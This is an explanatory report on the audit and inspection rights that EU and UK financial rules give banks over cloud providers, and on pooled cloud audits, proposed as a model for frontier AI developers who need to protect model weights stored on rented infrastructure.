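# Banks' audit rights over cloud providers as a model for AI developers

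## Why do banks have a right to inspect their cloud providers?

Banks in the European Union and the United Kingdom run a growing share of their business on computers owned by other companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Financial regulation in both places gives banks a right to inspect these suppliers, which can mean entering buildings, examining systems and records, and questioning staff. Several banks may inspect a supplier together, and public authorities can supervise the most important suppliers themselves. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, rent computers from many of the same suppliers and use them to store the files that make up their models. The banks' arrangement is therefore one possible template for protecting those files.

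### What the provider controls

Cloud computing means renting computing power and storage over a network. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the US government's standard definition, describes a shared pool of resources that customers take up and release as needed, with very little involvement from the provider. The provider reassigns these resources among many customers as demand changes. A customer generally does not know exactly where its data is stored, though it may be able to choose the country or data centre. Some customers rent a finished application such as email, some rent a platform for their own programs, and some rent only processing and storage, on which they can install any software they like. The last option gives the customer the most control, but even then the customer "does not manage or control the underlying cloud infrastructure" (Mell and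 Grance, 2011).

A few very large companies, known as hyperscalers, dominate the market for cloud infrastructure. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Cloud Report*, a 2023 study of how American financial firms use the cloud, cites an estimate that Amazon Web Services (AWS) earned nearly 39% of the market's worldwide revenue in 2021, Microsoft Azure 21% and Google Cloud 7%.

Cloud providers and their customers share the work of security. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* calls the provider's part security "of" the cloud and the customer's part security "in" the cloud. For a rented virtual machine, AWS looks after the building, the hardware, the network and the software that splits one physical computer into several virtual ones. The customer looks after the operating system it installs, its programs and its firewall settings. Each has to patch flaws in its own part. The division depends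 on the service. For its storage products, AWS runs the operating system too, and the provider always handles physical protection.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury found that most publicly reported cloud incidents resulted from clients' choices. In a major 2019 incident, an intruder scanned AWS customers for a common configuration mistake and found 30 cases to exploit. A right to inspect AWS would not have helped those customers, because the mistake was in their own configurations.

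Inspection matters for the parts of a cloud service that the provider controls, because the customer can't repair them or see them properly. In December 2021, researchers disclosed vulnerabilities in Log4j, a very widely used piece of software. Cloud customers could patch their own systems but had to wait for the providers to patch theirs. Some financial firms told the Treasury that they had not known how many data centres they relied on until something went wrong at the provider.

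Part of this opacity is deliberate, because keeping people out is a security measure. The Register's *AWS CISO needs permission to visit his data centres* (2012) reports that even Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's chief information security officer, needed a vice-president's permission to visit a data centre. Customers could not visit at all, and Schmidt said that "tours are not instructive". AWS now admits outsiders only if an approved employee applies on their behalf with a business reason, according to its *Data Center Controls*. The permission covers a stated area for a limited time, and staff escort the visitor. This caution is reasonable because the same halls hold other customers' data.

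Even a walk through the building would miss much of what a customer needs to know. AWS says that its operators have no technical means of reading customer data on its main computing service, that it can trace every operator's action to a named person, and that sensitive operations need more than one person's approval. These are strong protections if the claims are true. AWS promises by contract that it designs its systems this way, but the customer cannot confirm this from outside.

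### An audit right and an assurance report

In an audit, an independent examiner compares evidence with a standard or a set of promises and reports where they differ. At a data centre, the evidence might be security camera footage, a test of the electronic locks, or interviews with the staff who destroy old disks. The largest cloud providers are audited extensively, and AWS says external auditors check more than 2,600 requirements each year.

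Customers usually see the outcome as an assurance report, which the provider commissions and shares with whoever needs it. The best-known kind is the SOC 2 report, for which an accountant working to American professional standards examines the provider's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A type I report describes the controls at one moment and rests largely on documents, while a type II report covers how they worked over a period. Providers also seek certification under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. A SOC 2 examination ends in a report rather than a certificate, according to arc42's *SOC 2*, a reference page for software architects.

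One SOC 2 examination can serve thousands of customers, but the provider hires the examiner and has a large say in what the examination covers. SOC 2 prescribes no specific controls, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury noted that this flexibility could limit the examination's independence and usefulness. Some of the financial firms it interviewed called the reports helpful but not sufficient for judging the risks of a particular service. Firms also asked for information that the providers' documents didn't provide, such as the actual results of security tests.

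An audit right in a contract lets the customer inspect the supplier's premises, systems, records and staff practices, using its own auditors or outside ones it hires. The customer chooses what to investigate and sees the evidence directly. For example, a bank can find out who could remove a disk from a certain building and who would notice. A bank relying on a SOC 2 report would have to trust that the accountant had looked into this. In practice, a bank can read the report first and use its own audit to investigate the gaps.

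Providers usually charge banks for the time and materials an audit takes. Some told the Treasury that they doubted the value of audits, arguing that repeated visits to data centres added little assurance and were hard to accommodate at scale without weakening security for everyone else on the site. This argument is persuasive for physical tours, because later banks will learn the same things as the first. It is less persuasive for staff access and internal software, which change often and can't be checked on a tour.

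### Why responsibility stays with the bank

A bank's supervisor must be able to examine how the bank runs. When a bank keeps its computers on its own premises, the supervisor can examine them there. Outsourcing moves the same work to the premises of a company that is not a bank. If responsibility moved with the work, a bank could escape its legal duties by signing a contract, and the supervisor could no longer examine systems on which payments and deposits depend.

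Financial rules do not allow this. The main EU text is *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA. It applies to "financial entities", which include banks, insurers, exchanges and other firms. Those that buy information technology services "shall, at all times, remain fully responsible" for meeting their obligations. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury, American firms are likewise responsible for the resilience of their own business, whatever the terms of their cloud contracts.

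Banks are responsible for their cloud providers' failures. That responsibility alone does not require a right to inspect, since a company can pay for the damage afterwards, but this does not work well for banks. A failed payment system hurts people who have no contract with anyone involved, and compensation comes too late to prevent a panic. Supervisors therefore want banks to check their providers beforehand, and they want to be able to examine the providers directly. DORA also requires that a bank be able to end a contract if the arrangement stops the authorities from supervising the bank effectively.

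### Three layers of access

A bank's most basic form of access comes from its own contract with the provider, which typically allows an audit by the bank, someone it appoints or its regulator. How useful this right is depends on the bank's bargaining power. In a position paper written before DORA was adopted, the Association of German Banks called it a challenge to get global providers "with their considerable market power" to accept terms specific to banking. The European Union observed in DORA's preamble that financial firms often had difficulty enforcing even the audit rights already in their contracts.

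Banks can also audit a provider together. Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, founded the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group in 2017. Its members, which are banks, insurers and similar institutions, form joint audit teams from their own employees. Pooling audits spreads the cost and partly addresses providers' complaints about repeat visits.

Neither arrangement addresses the danger of many banks depending on the same provider. Each bank can judge its own exposure, but none is responsible for working out what would happen if a hyperscaler failed them all at once. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee monitors risks to the UK financial system as a whole. In 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on a few providers could endanger financial stability without more direct oversight, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). The EU reasoned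 similarly. Public authorities in both places can now select the most important suppliers and investigate them directly, without relying on any bank's contract.

These layers took shape within about eight years:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The Bank of England's committee begins monitoring the financial sector's reliance on cloud providers |
| 2019 | The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU supervisory body, issues its guidelines on outsourcing |
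| December 2022 | The EU adopts DORA |
| 2023 | The UK Parliament creates the legal basis for overseeing "critical third parties" in the Financial Services and Markets Act |
| December 2023 | UK financial regulators consult on detailed rules for those suppliers |
| January 2025 | DORA begins to apply |

### What AI developers have to protect

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well. The finished weights hold what the model has learned. The American research organisation RAND (2024) treats them as the most important thing for a developer to secure because they concentrate the whole cost of development in one place. It cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The weights take up some terabytes, which fit on a handful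 of ordinary disks.

Developers keep weights on hyperscalers' machines because they need the processors. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together, and serving it to the public takes many more. Few companies own that much equipment, so most developers rent at least part of it. OpenAI has trained models on Microsoft's machines, and Anthropic on Amazon's and Google's. A chip can only run a model whose weights it can read, so the weights have to go to the rented machines. The developer also can't keep them on an isolated computer because, as RAND notes, commercial models have to be available online. The weights of a model in daily use are therefore in buildings, on hardware and near staff that the developer does not control.

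So far the developer's position resembles the bank's, but the harm each has most reason to fear is different. Financial rules on the cloud developed largely in response to the risk of interruption. EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, the EU's official summary of DORA, describes the aim as ensuring that firms can withstand, respond to and recover from disruptions and threats. HM Treasury may designate a supplier only if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. DORA also covers data confidentiality, but the typical emergency is an outage, which is temporary. When several AWS services failed across an entire region in December 2021, the disruption lasted some hours. Engineers found and fixed the cause, and AWS made changes to prevent a recurrence.

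Copying a model's weights doesn't interrupt the developer's service, so the developer may not discover the theft for months, if ever. Nobody can recall the copy afterward. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked". Whoever holds the copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. To do so, they need the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND considers that harder to keep secret than the weights and thinks a thief might infer it from them. They also need computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

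An inspector interested in outages can ask how fast a service recovers and watch a test. An inspector interested in the security of model weights has to judge whether anyone on the provider's side could copy them unnoticed, which is harder to establish and leaves less room for error. There are therefore two questions to answer: whether AI developers could obtain rights like the banks' without a financial regulator backing them in the negotiation, and whether they should have those rights, by law if necessary, given what an inspector can find out and what an inspection costs.

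## What must a cloud contract give a bank?

EU law lists the clauses a bank must have in its contract with a cloud provider, and an AI developer that wanted the same rights would have to ask for them. Some clauses are compulsory in every contract for information and communication technology (ICT) services. Others, including the right to audit, are compulsory only where the service supports a "critical or important function", such as processing payments. A function is critical or important if its failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, interrupt its services or stop it from meeting the conditions of its licence.

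### From the 2019 guidelines to DORA

Banks' audit rights are older than DORA. The European Banking Authority (EBA) set them out in its 2019 *Guidelines on outsourcing arrangements* (EBA/GL/2019/02). A bank that outsourced a critical or important function had to obtain full access for itself, its supervisors and anyone they appointed. This covered the provider's offices and operation centres, its staff and external auditors, and the systems, networks and data behind the service. The bank also needed unrestricted rights to inspect and audit. For less important functions, it could accept narrower access and audit rights, depending on the risk.

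The EBA made some allowances for providers. Banks had to give reasonable notice of a visit, unless an emergency prevented it or the warning would have defeated the purpose of the audit. When customers shared equipment, auditors had to avoid endangering other customers' service or confidentiality. Banks could also audit jointly, or use certificates and audit reports that the provider supplied. For critical functions, though, they could not rely indefinitely on the provider's documents alone. They had to check that the reports covered the right systems, were up to date and tested whether the controls worked, and they had to keep the right to carry out their own audits.

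A critic quoted by Computer Weekly said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "would just not accept" customers turning up at their data centres all the time. The EBA partly addressed this objection by allowing banks to pool their audits.

For cloud services, DORA has now largely replaced these guidelines. Both sets of rules covered technology outsourcing when DORA began to apply, and PayTechLaw's *From Outsourcing to Third Party Arrangements* describes the EBA's revision as a way to end this double regulation. The EBA (2025) opened a consultation on new guidelines for non-ICT services in July 2025 and published the final text, EBA/GL/2026/09, on 18 September 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's briefing dated 1 October, the EBA will repeal the 2019 guidelines when the new ones take effect, but it had not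 yet set a date. Firms will then have two years to adapt their existing contracts for critical or important functions.

A bank that rents servers can ignore most of this, because DORA governs its contract either way. The difficult cases are services that are only partly technological, such as a call centre that runs on its operator's own software. Morrison Foerster notes that in these cases the bank has to judge whether the technology is a large enough part of the service for DORA to apply.

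### The terms DORA requires

DORA lists the required terms in Article 30, *Key contractual provisions* (European Union, 2022). The whole contract has to be in one written document that both sides can keep on paper or download. This matters because cloud providers' standard terms often refer to web pages that the provider can change.

| Subject | Every ICT contract | Added for critical or important functions |
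|---|---|---|
| Service | A full description, the agreed service levels, and whether the provider may subcontract important parts | Precise performance targets, so that the bank can act quickly when the provider misses them |
| Location | The countries or regions where the provider runs the service and keeps the data, with advance notice of any move | Nothing further |
| Data | Terms on availability, authenticity, integrity and confidentiality, and on returning the data if the provider fails or the contract ends | Security measures that suit the bank's own regulatory duties |
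| Incidents | Help from the provider, free or at a price fixed beforehand | Notice of developments that might materially affect the agreed service, and contingency plans that the provider tests |
| Authorities | Full cooperation with the bank's supervisors and with the authorities that wind up failing banks | Access, inspection and audit by the supervisor |
| Checks by the bank | Conditions for the provider to join the bank's security training | Continuous monitoring, access, inspection and audit, and the provider's participation in security tests |
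| Ending the contract | Termination rights and notice periods | An exit strategy with a compulsory transition period |

Confidentiality is on the basic list, but Article 30 only requires the contract to have terms about it. How strong those terms are depends on the negotiation and on the bank's other legal duties. The duty to give notice of developments also suits outages better than theft. A provider has to warn the bank about anything that might materially affect its ability to deliver the service at the agreed levels, but copying the bank's data may not affect those levels. A bank concerned about secrecy would benefit from a separate contractual duty to report unauthorised access.

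The security tests in the table are threat-led penetration tests, in which specialists use the methods of real attackers against a firm's live systems. Only firms that the authorities select have to run them, normally at least every three years. The provider must take part and cooperate fully. Unlike a review of documents, these tests can show whether an attack gets through.

Where public authorities have written standard clauses for a service, banks and providers must consider using them. They remain free to reject the clauses, since DORA's preamble describes their use as voluntary.

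### The audit clause

Article 30(3)(e) requires the contract to give the bank a right to monitor the provider's performance continuously, which includes the right to audit. The bank, an auditor it appoints and the bank's supervisor must have "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". Neither other contracts nor the provider's own policies may obstruct their use. AWS vets and escorts visitors, which is probably acceptable if the bank's auditors can still enter and inspect what they came to see, but a policy that limited them to a prepared tour would not be acceptable.

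Auditors may also take copies of relevant documents on site, "if they are critical to the operations" of the provider. The provider could use this condition to refuse copies of a record that matters greatly to a bank but little to the provider's operations, such as a log of who opened a certain cabinet. The bank can avoid this dispute by naming in the contract the records it will want to copy, such as access logs, lists of staff permissions and the results of security tests.

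The main concession to providers is that the parties have a right to agree on "alternative assurance levels" if an audit would affect other clients' rights. Suppose the bank's auditors want to search a storage system that also holds the data of a hospital and two competing banks. The provider could offer to have an independent examiner search it and report only what concerns the bank. The bank would have to agree, because the European Union gives the provider no power to impose a substitute. It also provides no procedure for resolving a disagreement. The negotiation starts from the bank's unrestricted right, so it is up to the provider to offer a good enough alternative.

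Providers must also cooperate fully with on-site inspections by the bank, its appointed auditor, its supervisor or the Lead Overseer, the EU authority responsible for a provider under direct oversight. The contract must cover the scope, procedure and frequency of these inspections, so the parties can settle practical matters such as badges, notice and working hours before an inspection becomes urgent.

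DORA lets the smallest firms give up the right to audit a cloud provider themselves. It defines a microenterprise as a financial firm with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets, with exceptions for exchanges and similar infrastructure. Such a firm may agree to leave the audit to an independent third party appointed by the provider, and can still ask that third party for information and assurance at any time. This is close to an ordinary assurance report, except that the customer can question the examiner. The option is meant for firms that could never afford to audit a hyperscaler, and larger banks can't use it.

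### How often a bank may audit

Article 28, the European Union's *Key principles for a sound management of ICT third-party risk*, sets out how banks must use their audit rights. A bank must decide in advance how often it will audit and which areas it will cover, based on the risk and following accepted audit standards. If the service is technically complex, the bank must also verify that the auditors have the necessary skills, whether they are its own staff, an outside firm or a pool of auditors.

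Some contracts set a maximum number of audits, such as one a year, because providers want to know how many to expect. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the supervision of EU securities markets, clarified in *Audit frequency limitations* (2025) that DORA allows a maximum if the bank agrees to it and the provider has not imposed it. The bank must also be able to carry out an extra audit whenever it finds one necessary to comply with DORA, for example when it doubts that the provider is performing the contract properly.

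That leaves some room for dispute when a hyperscaler offers every bank the same cap and never changes it, because it is hard to tell whether a bank agreed to the cap or had to accept it. ESMA offers no test for this. The right to an extra audit is the more useful half of the answer, because a bank can rely on it without proving anything about the negotiation.

Pooled audits raise a similar problem of consent. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), ESMA's counterpart for insurance, considered a technology supplier owned only by financial firms. The owners wanted to approve a single auditor at the supplier's general meeting, and to let a regular joint audit replace their individual audits in normal times. EIOPA's *DORA 252* (2025) allows joint audits of this kind and lets the firms organise the decision among themselves. But each firm's board is still responsible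 for approving the auditor and the frequency, scope and method of the audit. Each firm must also keep the right to ask for changes to the audit clauses and, whatever the majority decides, to carry out its own audit if it thinks that more appropriate.

Neither answer is legally binding, but both come from the authorities that coordinate national supervisors across the EU, so a bank that ignored them would need a good explanation.

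### When certificates are not enough

Most banks would rather read a report than send a team to a data centre, and the rules let them do so within limits. The limits are in Article 8 of Delegated Regulation 2024/1773, a more detailed law that supplements DORA. Under this article, the European Union's *Contractual clauses*, every bank needs a written policy that provides for four ways of checking a provider of critical services:

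- an audit by the bank's own auditors or by a third party it appoints
- a pooled audit or pooled security test, where appropriate
- a third-party certificate, where appropriate
- an audit report supplied by the provider, where appropriate

The words "where appropriate" qualify every method except the bank's own audit, which suggests that the bank's audit is the basis and the other methods supplement it or reduce the work it involves. The bank also may not rely solely on certificates and the provider's reports "over time", a period the European Union did not define. A bank could presumably rely on reports alone for its first year with a provider, but not for the whole of a long contract.

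In the meantime, the bank may use such certificates and reports only if it meets eight conditions. Among other things, it has to identify the systems and key controls that matter to it and make sure that current and future versions cover them. It has to be satisfied with the provider's audit plan and with the competence of whoever carried out the work. It must read the reports thoroughly and continuously, and check that they are not out of date. The examiners must have followed widely recognised professional standards and tested whether the key controls work in practice. A SOC 2 type I report would therefore not be enough on its own, but a type II report could be.

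The remaining conditions concern the contract, which must give the bank two rights. The bank must be able to ask, at reasonable intervals, for the certificate or report to cover other systems and controls. It must also be able to carry out individual and pooled audits at its own discretion, at the agreed frequency. Because the bank may use the certificate only while it holds this audit right, it can't give up the right in return for a good certificate.

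All these duties fall on the bank. If a provider refuses the required terms, a bank that signs anyway breaks the rules, while the provider's main penalty is losing a customer. The rules influence providers only because every bank in the EU has to ask for the same terms.

### What supervisors expect

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, published a *Guide on outsourcing cloud services to cloud service providers* in July 2025. The guide explains how the ECB understands the existing rules and lists "good practices" that its inspectors have seen at banks. It is not legally binding and adds no requirements to DORA, but it still matters to the banks under ECB supervision because the ECB examines them and judges whether their arrangements are adequate.

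DORA requires an audit clause only for critical or important functions, but the ECB advises banks in its guide to include the right to access, inspect and audit in their cloud contracts generally. The ECB is concerned that most banks know their providers only through the providers' own statements and certificates. Such a bank may have no first-hand knowledge of its provider's premises, internal systems, subcontractors or emergency plans. If it compromises on its audit rights, its internal auditors may be unable to review the arrangement independently.

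Much of the guide is about confidentiality, on which Article 30 has little detail. Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, another supplement to DORA, already requires banks to encrypt data in storage, in transit and, where feasible, during processing. The ECB adds that no other customer should share a bank's encryption keys, and that the bank should have a procedure for justifying each access to a key. Banks should also use tools to log and monitor the provider's access to their systems and data. Supervisors often find that nobody has settled who manages access rights and encryption keys, which the guide describes as a major source of disruption. The guide also recommends that contracts explain how the provider will calculate the cost of an on-site audit. Otherwise a provider could discourage audits by charging a lot for them.

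The United Kingdom has reached much the same result through the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Its supervisory statement SS2/21, *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (2021), sets expectations rather than rules. For important outsourcing, which the PRA calls "material", the contract should give the bank, its auditors and the regulators full access and unrestricted rights to audit and obtain information. Banks can use certificates, reports and pooled audits, but they should assess whether these are adequate. If an on-site audit could create unmanageable risks for the provider or its other customers, the bank and the provider may agree on another method that gives equivalent assurance, such as adding specific controls to the next assurance report. The bank should keep its right to visit and tell its supervisor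 about the substitute. SS2/21 is clearer on this point than DORA, which permits alternative assurance without stating that it has to be as good.

### Leaving the provider

An audit is of little use if the bank cannot leave the provider because of what it finds. Article 28 therefore requires the bank to be able to end the contract in four situations: the provider seriously breaks the law or the contract; monitoring reveals circumstances that could alter the service; evidence shows that the provider manages ICT risk poorly, particularly in protecting data; or the supervisor can no longer supervise the bank effectively because of the arrangement. The ECB suggests further grounds for banks to consider, including a sale of the provider, a move of the data centre to another country and a significant change in a subcontractor's cybersecurity risk.

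Moving a service out of a provider's cloud is harder than ending the contract. For critical or important functions, the European Union requires that a bank be able to leave without disrupting its business or harming its customers. The bank must have a documented and sufficiently tested plan for transferring the service and its data to another provider or back to itself, and the contract must include a transition period in which the old provider continues the service. The ECB would like banks to test the most critical steps periodically and have someone who did not write the plan check that it is feasible. It also points out that a cloud provider can technically cut off any customer at any moment, in a way that neither the customer nor another provider could reverse. The bank therefore needs a plan for a sudden departure as well as an orderly one, because a contract can't prevent a cutoff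 even if it makes one a breach.

### An example: the engineer and the encryption keys

Suppose a bank stores its customers' encrypted account records with a large cloud provider and keeps the keys in the provider's key-storage service. The bank's security team notices that someone used a key at 3 a.m., when none of the bank's systems should have needed it. One of the provider's engineers was working on the service at that hour. The engineer may have done nothing wrong, but anyone who has both the keys and the encrypted records can read the records.

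The bank can replace the keys immediately, without anyone's permission. This protects the records from now on, but it doesn't protect copies of the records that someone has already taken along with the old keys. The bank needs the provider's help to find out whether such copies exist.

On the same day, the bank can ask for help under the incident clause, which every ICT contract must contain. The provider must assist free of charge or at a price agreed beforehand. DORA sets no deadline for this help, so the speed depends on the contract. The bank may need it quickly, because if it classifies the event as a major incident, Delegated Regulation 2025/301 requires it to notify its supervisor within four hours of the classification and within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. The provider's strongest argument for delay is that no incident has occurred, because DORA defines an incident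 as an event that compromises the security of systems and harms data or services, and an unexplained log entry is only a reason to suspect one. A well-drafted clause would also cover suspected incidents.

The bank would next ask for records showing who could reach the key-storage service that night, who approved the work, which commands the engineer ran and whether any key left the system. It would be in the best position if it had followed the ECB's advice and arranged for its own logs of the provider's access. In Luxembourg it would have a further argument. The country's financial supervisor, the CSSF (2025), treats a service as cloud computing only if the provider's staff can't access a customer's data and systems without the customer's explicit prior agreement and a way for the customer to monitor the access. The exceptions are legal obligations and extreme emergencies, and after an emergency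 the provider should inform the customer. All such access must also be audited at least once a year. These conditions are part of a definition and don't entitle the bank to any particular log, but a provider that couldn't account for the engineer's access would have trouble showing that it still met them.

If the answers are late or unconvincing, the bank can send auditors. It does not have to wait for the next routine audit, because ESMA gives doubt about the proper performance of the contract as an example of a reason for an extra one. DORA does not fix a notice period, but the contract may set one. A few days for identity checks and an escort would be hard to object to. But if the provider deletes its logs after a month, a notice period of several weeks could mean the evidence is gone before the auditors arrive, which would impede the "effective exercise" of the right. The bank should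 ask the provider in writing on the first day to preserve the records.

On site, the auditors could interview the engineer and the manager who approved the work, compare the engineer's permissions with the task, and watch a test of whether someone with those permissions can export a key. The provider could reasonably stop them from browsing a log that includes other customers' activity, or from connecting their own equipment to a machine that stores other customers' keys. It would then have to agree on a substitute with the bank. An extract of only the bank's entries might be enough if an independent examiner confirmed that nothing relevant was missing. The provider may also charge for its staff's time if the contract allows it.

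The provider also can't refuse an audit on the grounds that its latest SOC 2 report found no problems, that a group of banks audited the service in the spring, or that company policy keeps customers away from its engineers. If it still refuses, the bank can turn to its supervisor, which has its own right of access under the contract and is entitled to the provider's full cooperation.

As a last resort, the bank can terminate the contract. The best-fitting ground for termination requires "evidenced weaknesses" in how the provider protects data, so the bank may need the audit to justify leaving. Poor logging could itself be such a weakness, even if nobody ever establishes what the engineer did. Moving the account records elsewhere could still take many months, and they would stay on the current provider's machines during the transition.

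## How do banks audit a cloud provider together?

A very large cloud provider runs hundreds of services and has data centres on several continents, and few banks have enough specialists to examine one alone. Many European banks and insurers therefore use their audit rights jointly, most prominently through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which Deutsche Börse founded in 2017.

### How the group began

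Deutsche Börse began using public cloud services in 2016, at first for developing and testing software. Before it could move regulated business there, it had to satisfy its supervisors. In the talk *Agile with compliance*, Tuffers, a co-founder of the company's cloud team, recalled that the supervisors were sceptical but supportive. They wanted Deutsche Börse to stay in control of everything it outsourced, so it had to both obtain an unrestricted right to audit and use it.

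When Deutsche Börse first told an American hyperscaler that it wanted to do a full audit, the idea was "not compatible with their culture", according to Tuffers. Deutsche Börse worked out the joint audit format in discussions and workshops with the providers and its regulator. It wanted partners partly because it was too small to audit all of AWS or Microsoft alone.

*Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG)*, a set of slides from Deutsche Börse (Girg and Bahnemann, 2018), describes the first two audits. The group tested the format on AWS in the second half of 2017. Some institutions, called the "crew", did the fieldwork, while "passengers" only helped to develop the concept and the broad scope. The pilot persuaded the members that a joint audit was workable, and in November 2017 they chose Microsoft Azure for the first "real" one. This time there were no passengers, and every institution taking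 part had to supply at least one auditor and a legal contact. The group planned to start on 1 February 2018, prepare until about April and finish the fieldwork and report by about July, if the legal groundwork was ready in time.

The group completed the Azure audit in 2018, and Microsoft agreed to repeat it every year, according to Deutsche Börse (2019). Deutsche Börse announced this along with a contract that allowed it to run regulated business on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft therefore had a commercial reason to accept the audit, since European financial firms could not lawfully have moved their important systems to a provider that refused. Deutsche Börse planned to move software testing and some internal business systems first, and core services later, in consultation with the authorities.

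In 2019, Deutsche Börse was pooling its auditors with eight other institutions, and by 2022 the group had more than 50 members, according to AWS.

### From the invitation to the report

A joint audit begins when the group and the provider agree on roles, a rough scope and a period. The group then openly invites regulated financial institutions to take part. Girg and Bahnemann list 15 further steps, nine of which come before the fieldwork.

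Every participant must already be a customer of the provider and have an unrestricted audit right in its own contract, so a bank can't join the group to make up for a missing audit clause. The group's coordinator sends the provider a list of the participants, and the provider confirms that each has the right.

A customer's confidentiality agreement with the provider would normally stop it from sharing what its auditors learned with other customers, so the provider issues waivers that let the participants share information for the audit. The group can't work together until it has these waivers, which gives the provider some influence over the timetable. The participants also sign a general agreement with each other when they join the group, and another for each audit that sets its scope and how many staff each institution will contribute. Members not taking part in an audit may discuss methods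 with the others but may not see any findings about the provider.

The participants then decide which risks are most serious and write a detailed audit plan. They send the provider a formal letter with the scope, the dates, the names of the participants and a first request for documents. The audit covers only the security of the cloud, from the data-centre site to the provider's staff and their access.

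During fieldwork, the auditors work in parallel teams. They read documents remotely, interview the provider's experts and inspect data centres and operations centres. As Tuffers explained, each institution takes responsibility for certain groups of controls, so together they can cover the whole provider.

The auditors write up their observations and go through them with the provider to correct factual errors. Suppose they report that 3 of 25 former employees in a sample still had working badges a week after leaving. The provider could show that one of the three had only moved to another team. It should not be able to remove the observation by arguing that a week is an acceptable delay, because the banks judge risk themselves. The distinction between correcting facts and judging risk may be less clear in practice, since a provider that sees a draft can also press for milder wording.

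All participants receive the full plans, evidence and reports, and each draws its own conclusions. For example, slow badge cancellation in Frankfurt would matter much more to a bank whose payment system runs there than to an insurer that only uses machines in Ireland. Separate conclusions also fit the rule that each institution remains responsible for its own outsourcing.

After the audit, the institutions ask the provider to fix the problems, either individually or as a group. ECIIA's *Template for comments*, a 2024 submission to the ECB from the European confederation of internal auditors' institutes, supports individual follow-up when a problem concerns only one institution, and describes this as consistent with the group's approach. At Deutsche Börse, Tuffers's team had to chase the providers until they had dealt with the findings. The group's procedure sets no deadline for fixing problems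 and no penalty for ignoring them. If a provider does nothing, each bank has to rely on its own contract.

CISPE, a European association of cloud infrastructure companies, had asked for a different design when the EBA consulted on recommendations for cloud outsourcing. In its submission, published by the EBA as *Response to consultation on recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers*, CISPE argued that physical access to data centres is itself a risk and that banks should use certificates and assurance reports before considering any audit, pooled or individual. If customers did pool their audits, CISPE said, they should agree the scope and method with the provider, appoint an independent auditor and pay for the work.

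The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group fully follows only the last of these suggestions, as its members pay their own costs, including travel. The members write the detailed scope themselves, and they decided against hiring one firm to audit for all of them. A member may bring in outside auditors, but only under its own direction. The supervisors wanted the banks to be in control of their outsourcing, and a bank learns more about its provider by sending its own staff than by reading another firm's report. The drawback is that a bank's internal auditors might well have less experience of cloud systems than an outside firm.

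### The Cloud Controls Matrix and C5

Dozens of institutions can audit together only if they agree on what to test. The group uses the Cloud Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security controls published by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance. The controls are specific to cloud services and fall into domains such as identity and access management, change control, logging and monitoring, and encryption and key management.

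The Cloud Security Alliance also publishes detailed instructions for auditors. Its *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* accompanies a newer matrix and reuses steps from the older one. For one control, the auditor checks whether the provider keeps and reviews a list of the standards, laws and contracts it must comply with, whether senior management oversees this work, and whether the list informs the provider's audit plan. Another control requires a process for managing audits, from planning to scheduling repairs. The auditor examines the policy, then checks whether the provider has set up audit programmes.

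German insurers use another catalogue, the Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue, or C5. Germany's federal cybersecurity authority, the BSI, released it in 2016 and revised it in 2020, according to AWS's *Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue*. The choice of catalogue is largely a matter of convenience. In its *Appendix I to the SBA Cloud Guidelines* (2020), the Swiss Bankers Association accepts C5, SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and the Cloud Security Alliance's assurance scheme, among others, as a basis for an audit. It lets banks rely on a provider's reports and suggests a pooled audit when they want a more detailed examination.

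Using a catalogue that the provider already knows saves time, because its staff have the evidence ready. According to Tuffers, Deutsche Börse moved towards the Cloud Controls Matrix partly because it was more compatible with what the providers had. The disadvantage is that the audit can duplicate existing work. AWS already gives customers evidence of its compliance with C5, so an audit based on C5 checks many of the same things. How much the audit adds depends on how fully the auditors use their freedom to choose the samples and keep questioning the experts.

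### What pooling saves

Girg and Bahnemann illustrate the savings with an example in which one ordinary audit takes the provider 100 units of effort. Two separate audits by two banks then take 200 units. If 80 units of each audit are the same for both banks, the provider does that part only once and does the remaining 20 units separately for each bank. The total is 80 + 20 + 20 = 120 units, a saving of 40%.

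The same reasoning works for any number of banks, N. Separate audits take 100N units of the provider's effort, and a joint audit takes 80 + 20N. If the banks divide the common part equally, each also saves effort, spending 20 + 80/N units instead of 100.

| Banks | Provider's effort, separate audits | Provider's effort, joint audit | Provider's saving | Effort per bank, joint audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
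| 2 | 200 | 120 | 40% | 60 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 280 | 72% | 28 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 1,080 | 78% | 21.6 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few banks. It cannot exceed 80%, however many banks join, because each one adds its own 20 units. With 50 banks, these individual units make up 1,000 of the 1,080 total.

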